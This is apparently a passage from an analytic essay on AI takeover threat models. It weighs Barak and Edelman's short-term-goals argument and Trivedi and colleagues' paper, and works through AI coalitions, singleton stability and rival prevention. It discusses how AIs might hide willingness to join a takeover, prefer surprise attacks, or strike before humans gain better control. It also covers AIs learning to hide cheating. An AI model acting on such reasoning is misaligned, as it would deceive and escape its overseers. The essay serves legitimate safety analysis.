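Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a stock portfolio for next week. A strategy to raise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it. They argue that an AI could take control only if powerful AIs with long-term goals exist and AIs with short-term goals are much less powerful in several important fields. Otherwise, people could use the short-term AIs to keep up.

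Barak and Edelman doubt this mainly because of chaos. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but neither beats the seasonal average for a date months ahead. They expect the same in business and politics, where many unpredictable people interact. Superior intelligence would then help an AI engineer much more than an AI chief executive. This would limit long-range strategy, and that kind of limit can protect the weaker side.

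The argument is sound for quantities that fluctuate within fixed bounds, such as temperature, but much weaker for quantities that accumulate, such as wealth and technology. Suppose two economies' growth rates each vary randomly from year to year, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and one economy grows 1 point faster on average. In any single year, that economy has a 59% chance of growing more than the other. Over 25 years the chance is 88%, and over 100 years it is 99%. A small, steady advantage becomes easier to see over a long period, even though nobody can forecast the individual years.

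Barak and Edelman could reply that superior intelligence adds little to choosing a strategy for a century, because a simple rule such as "invest more" captures most of what is predictable over that time. They may be right, but carrying out the strategy depends on engineering, research and other short-term work, where they expect AI to excel.

An AI can also gain power without an elaborate long-term plan, by taking one useful step, seeing what happens and then choosing the next. Similarly, a controller can hold a chaotic system in place while predicting only one step ahead. Chaos is a more serious obstacle to a plan that can't recover from a first failure, such as a surprise attack.

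Barak and Edelman support their view of leadership with test scores from the Swedish army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, executives would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

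That doesn't follow if leadership depends on several abilities. Suppose it depends equally on ten independent traits, one of which is the ability that the army tested. Someone whose total is 3 standard deviations above average will, on average, be only 3/√10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above average on each trait. The executives' scores are consistent with intelligence being one useful trait among many, but we can't infer from them what a mind far outside the human range could do.

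Barak and Edelman also doubt that an AI could manipulate people, and compare the task to persuading a dog to give up a bone. But a person can usually get the bone by offering something the dog likes better, a trade another dog would be unlikely to think of.

They also argue that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding its results, works badly if the reward comes only after a long series of actions. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts get through 100 actions but only about 0.004% get through 1,000. A game-playing program can return to an earlier position and try again, which is impossible in a war. These problems make it harder to train an AI directly for long-range strategy, although developers can reward intermediate results or train it in simulations.

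The large teams of agents that proved theorems in 2026 worked for days on a single problem, longer than most people expected in 2022. Proving a theorem is still a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense, however long it takes, because a computer can check the proof. These results therefore don't refute the essay, but they show that a short-term goal can require days of work by many agents.

The defenders' AIs also have to be reliable. Barak and Edelman expect an AI trained on separate short tasks to maximize its score on each one, without sacrificing any for the sake of later ones. But developers sometimes discover cheating weeks later and train the AI not to repeat it. The AI may learn to stop cheating, or to avoid only the kinds of cheating that people eventually notice. In the second case, it has learned to look further ahead. If many short-term AIs had that flaw, the people who relied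 on them for defence would be much weaker than the essay assumes.

### Opponents who adapt

An opponent, unlike a weather system, might change its behaviour to defeat a forecast. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that such reactions make one-sided optimization undermine itself. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its developers train and test it as if the world wouldn't react to it. In one of their examples, restaurant-booking AIs make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and tables end up empty while hundreds of people can't get dinner.

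Let θ measure how aggressively an agent exploits a pattern in past data. When it raises θ, the change in its real performance is

direct gain + Σ (effect of opponent j's change on the agent) × (how much opponent j changes).

The direct gain is positive. Trivedi and colleagues assume that the opponents choose their best response, and that these responses change smoothly with θ and harm the agent. These assumptions make each term in the sum negative. If the opponents respond strongly enough, the sum outweighs the direct gain, and the agent does worse in reality as its results on past data improve.

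For example, suppose the agent's profit is θ(10 − r), where θ is the strength of its exploitation and r is the strength of its opponents' response. In the past data r is 0, so the agent expects a profit of 10θ and has reason to raise θ as far as it can. But if the opponents respond as strongly as they are exploited, r = θ and the real profit is θ(10 − θ), which peaks at 25 when θ = 5. At θ = 8, the agent expects a profit of 80 but gets 16.

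A more capable agent could try to predict the response. If it knew that r would equal θ, it would choose 5. Trivedi and colleagues argue that greater capability won't solve the problem in general, because a powerful new AI creates situations with no precedent in the data and opponents react to the forecast itself. The number of combinations is also enormous. An agent that models its opponents' model of its own model has to stop at some level and treat the remaining behaviour as fixed. They cite financial markets, where decades of better modelling haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders act on any pattern they find.

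These are good reasons to doubt that any agent could predict its opponents perfectly, but a rough prediction may be enough. If the agent in the example wrongly believed that r would be 0.8θ, it would choose θ = 6.25 and earn 23.4, which is 94% of the maximum. Its opponents face the same difficulties in predicting its behaviour, and are perhaps less able to overcome them.

The protection depends even more on whether opponents can respond in time. If the agent acts so fast that r is still 0 when the outcome is decided, it gets the full 80 at θ = 8. Trivedi and colleagues note that an AI's behaviour can change in days, while organizations and laws often take months or years to change. Adaptation is therefore a much better defence against a long campaign than against a single surprise move, so an attacker would have reason to choose the surprise move.

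They also argue that even perfect prediction wouldn't be enough to control an open society, because people resist or withdraw from arrangements they consider illegitimate. This applies to an AI that needs voluntary cooperation, but it would matter much less to one that could do without human workers or force them to obey.

The paper concludes that a solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative. Cooperation here means the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. This conclusion doesn't show that such an AI would lose a contest. An uncooperative AI might damage the society around it without taking over, or it might take over and rule badly.

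### Many AIs that act as one

A takeover could begin with many AIs of similar power acting together, rather than with one AI far ahead of the rest. They would count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense if they formed a single agency at the highest level.

One reason to expect otherwise is that power is usually spread out. Wealth, military strength and company revenue are distributed very unequally, but a single person, country or company rarely has 80% of the total. Different developers train different AIs, and even copies of one model may acquire different aims through later training. Two copies could also have the same selfish goal, such as "keep me running", which would put them in conflict.

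AIs' ability to coordinate will also probably grow gradually. They might first cooperate on small tasks, then in whole companies, and only much later act as a single agent. People would see power becoming more concentrated and could respond before the AIs were able to unite completely. By this argument, perfect coordination among AIs isn't an urgent problem.

Gradual growth in ability can still change the outcome abruptly. Suppose a takeover requires at least 60 of 100 equally powerful AIs to act together, and each joins independently with the same probability. If that probability is 50%, the chance that enough of them join is about 3%. At 60% it is 54%, and at 70% it is about 99%. The AIs might also hide their willingness to join, which would give people even less warning. And people don't always act on warnings, as the slow response to climate change shows.

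Separate AIs might be able to merge, which human allies can't do. The AIs' developers could pool their computers, data and methods to train one successor. The two sides would still have to agree on whose goals the successor should have, and each would need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the training. If AIs found a reliable way to merge, they would have a real advantage over a human coalition.

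A coalition of AIs might also prefer trade to war. Suppose $100 trillion is at stake, the coalition has a 90% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20% of the wealth. Fighting would bring the coalition $72 trillion on average and its opponents $8 trillion. Both sides would do better with any deal that gave the coalition between $72 trillion and $92 trillion.

Such a deal is hard to keep if power is shifting. If people were about to learn how to control AIs better, the coalition's chance of victory might fall to 50% within a year. Each side could then expect $40 trillion from a war, and people would have reason to demand a new deal that left the coalition with at most $60 trillion. Unless people could bind themselves in advance to the original deal, the coalition might do better by attacking immediately. It might also care much more about the resources of space than about anything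 a war on Earth would destroy. But legal rights and secure property for AIs could make peace more attractive.

Secrecy is harder for a coalition than for a single agent. If each of 60 independent members has a 1% chance of revealing the plan, there is a 45% chance that at least one does. Copies of one AI would be less exposed to this risk, because they would probably all keep the secret or all reveal it.

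The limits on communication apply most strongly after a victory. The members can attack together after agreeing only on a time and a set of targets, but to govern together they have to divide the world's resources among members with different aims, which can take vastly more communication. If they failed to agree, there would be a multipolar outcome among AIs, so humans could lose control of the world without a singleton ever forming.

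Separate AIs could also become a single agent without conspiring. As communication improves, companies and AIs may leave more of their decisions to larger networks, until they can no longer function alone. Bostrom sees a long trend toward larger political units in human history, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. This trend is some evidence for his view, but empires have also broken up many times.

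### Preventing new rivals

An agent that has overcome its rivals can stay in power without planning the economy. Stopping people from doing a few dangerous things takes far less information than steering the whole world to a chosen state.

To steer an economy with 12 million products, a planner has to choose 12 million quantities that fit together, since steel that goes into bridges can't go into ships. It also has to know what people want. If the planner only has to prevent anyone else from building a powerful AI, and 10,000 sites have enough chips to do so, it needs one yes-or-no answer about each site, or at most 10,000 bits per round of inspections. The decision about one site doesn't depend on the others, so inspectors can apply the same rule everywhere without a joint plan.

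Most of the limits in the earlier sections therefore have little effect on this step. Hayek's knowledge problem hardly arises, because the agent can close a factory without knowing how best to use it. The hardness results for teams concern decisions that depend on one another, and the decisions here mostly don't. Delay matters little too. If a new rival has a thousandth of the ruling agent's strength and doubles in strength every month, it needs ten months to catch up even if the ruling agent doesn't grow, so an inspection that takes a week is fast enough.

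Prevention has to succeed every time. If each of the 10,000 sites has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of hiding a dangerous project, there is a 63% chance each year that at least one will. Ashby's law also applies, since the ruler needs a response to each way a rival could arise. If better methods let people build a powerful AI with far fewer chips, the ruler might have to watch millions of sites.

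A ruler can reduce the number of missed projects by accepting more false alarms. A human government would hesitate to close every suspicious data centre, because hospitals and banks depend on them. An AI that no longer needed the human economy could close all of these data centres, so the limits on detection would restrict it less. Early on, an AI that still relied on human workers and power stations would have to be more careful.

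Successful prevention could last a very long time. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence and a global concentration of power among developments that could have extremely persistent effects. It says such developments are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes, but it doesn't express much confidence that they will happen.

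The long-run odds of a singleton depend heavily on how stable it is. If a singleton has a 1% chance of forming in any year and can never dissolve, the chance that one exists after a century is 63% and keeps rising towards certainty. If an existing singleton also has a 1% chance of dissolving each year, the chance that one exists levels off at 50%.

### Delegation and loyalty

The limits on central planning affect running the world well more than any other step of a takeover. But a singleton can avoid many of them by delegating. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid or would micromanage like a large bureaucracy. A superintelligent one might only enforce background conditions, such as security, so subtly that those living under it hardly noticed. It could leave production to markets or local AIs, as a central heating computer can leave the valves to the thermostats.

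The singleton then has to keep its local parts loyal and consistent. Keeping them consistent is difficult even when they all have the same goal. Parts that lose contact may work against each other, like the two sites that shared a budget, and parts with different experience may interpret a vague goal differently.

Any goals that today's language models have are spread through the same parameters as their knowledge, so a local part of an AI that went on learning might also change its goals. Loyalty would be easy to preserve if the goals were in a separate file, because the AI could keep three copies and follow the majority. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted, two or more would be corrupted only about 0.03% of the time.

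The centre could inspect a sample of its parts' decisions. If it checked one decision in 100 at random, it would have a 99% chance of catching a part that made 500 disloyal decisions, but only a 1% chance of catching a part that made one. A single decision might be enough to start a revolt, so the centre would also have to ensure that no part controlled enough weapons or computers to succeed alone. Human rulers have long divided their armies for the same reason, though this sometimes made the armies fight badly.

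A singleton that controls everything from one place has fewer problems with parts drifting from its goals, but it is slower and has less local knowledge. How far it can delegate depends on how well it can preserve its goals in parts that learn and act by themselves. This is an open technical problem, and an AI that solved it could run a very decentralized world without giving up power.

### Exploration and shared mistakes

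Even perfectly loyal parts of a single agent might all make the same mistake. In a world with many independent agents, some try things that others consider foolish, and a few turn out to be right. Biological populations benefit from variety in a similar way, since a parasite that can infect one plant in a uniform crop can probably infect them all. If better technology removed the other problems of coordination, this variety might be the main remaining advantage of a decentralized world.

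A singleton could create variety deliberately. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II, in a league of many versions with different strategies. The versions competed, but one company designed the league and used it for a single purpose. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton could use evolutionary methods to increase its internal diversity.

Large companies are often bad at developing radically new products, but many of the reasons are conflicts of interest that the parts of an AI with a common goal wouldn't have. For example, a new product may compete with an existing one whose manager has more influence, or the company may be unwilling to give the inventors the large ownership share that would motivate them. The parts of an AI could also share records of failed attempts, whereas independent inventors often repeat one another's failures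 without knowing it.

The harder problem is deciding which ideas to pursue. Copies that make identical judgments choose no better than one copy would, so adding more copies to explore ideas doesn't help if they all rely on the same judgment about which ones to pursue.

A singleton could train different judges, or set aside some resources for ideas that all its judges reject. If it tried a random 5% of the rejected ideas each year, it would take 20 years on average to reach any particular one. Random search is slow, but it doesn't require anyone to recognize an idea's value beforehand. Directed search is much faster, but it can repeatedly miss the same kinds of ideas. A singleton would need both, and would have to keep questioning the balance between them.

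In the long run, there seems to be no fundamental reason why a singleton couldn't maintain as much variety as a decentralized world. It could copy any random process that produces variety elsewhere, and it would have enough computing power to explore many paths at once. Whether it would succeed in practice is much less certain. Judges who differ enough to catch one another's mistakes may also come to disagree about the singleton's goals, and if the singleton keeps correcting them, they may become too similar again. The strong correlations among copies of today's models suggest that an AI in the near future would be bad at maintaining this variety.

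A singleton that explored badly could stagnate for centuries and still be secure, as long as it kept preventing new rivals. Bostrom points out that when a single country adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and its neighbours' success may encourage reform. None of these corrections would work on a bad singleton.

Shared mistakes are more dangerous to the singleton when they affect its security or its goals. Trivedi and colleagues similarly argue that a single AI, even a well-aligned one, would have no independent system to correct it if its alignment were subtly wrong or conditions changed beyond what its training covered. A singleton made of identical copies might overlook the same weakness in every power station it controlled. In a multipolar world, a rival could exploit such a failure. A singleton would have no rivals, but its own parts could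 exploit the failure, or the failure could cause a disaster with nobody outside to help.
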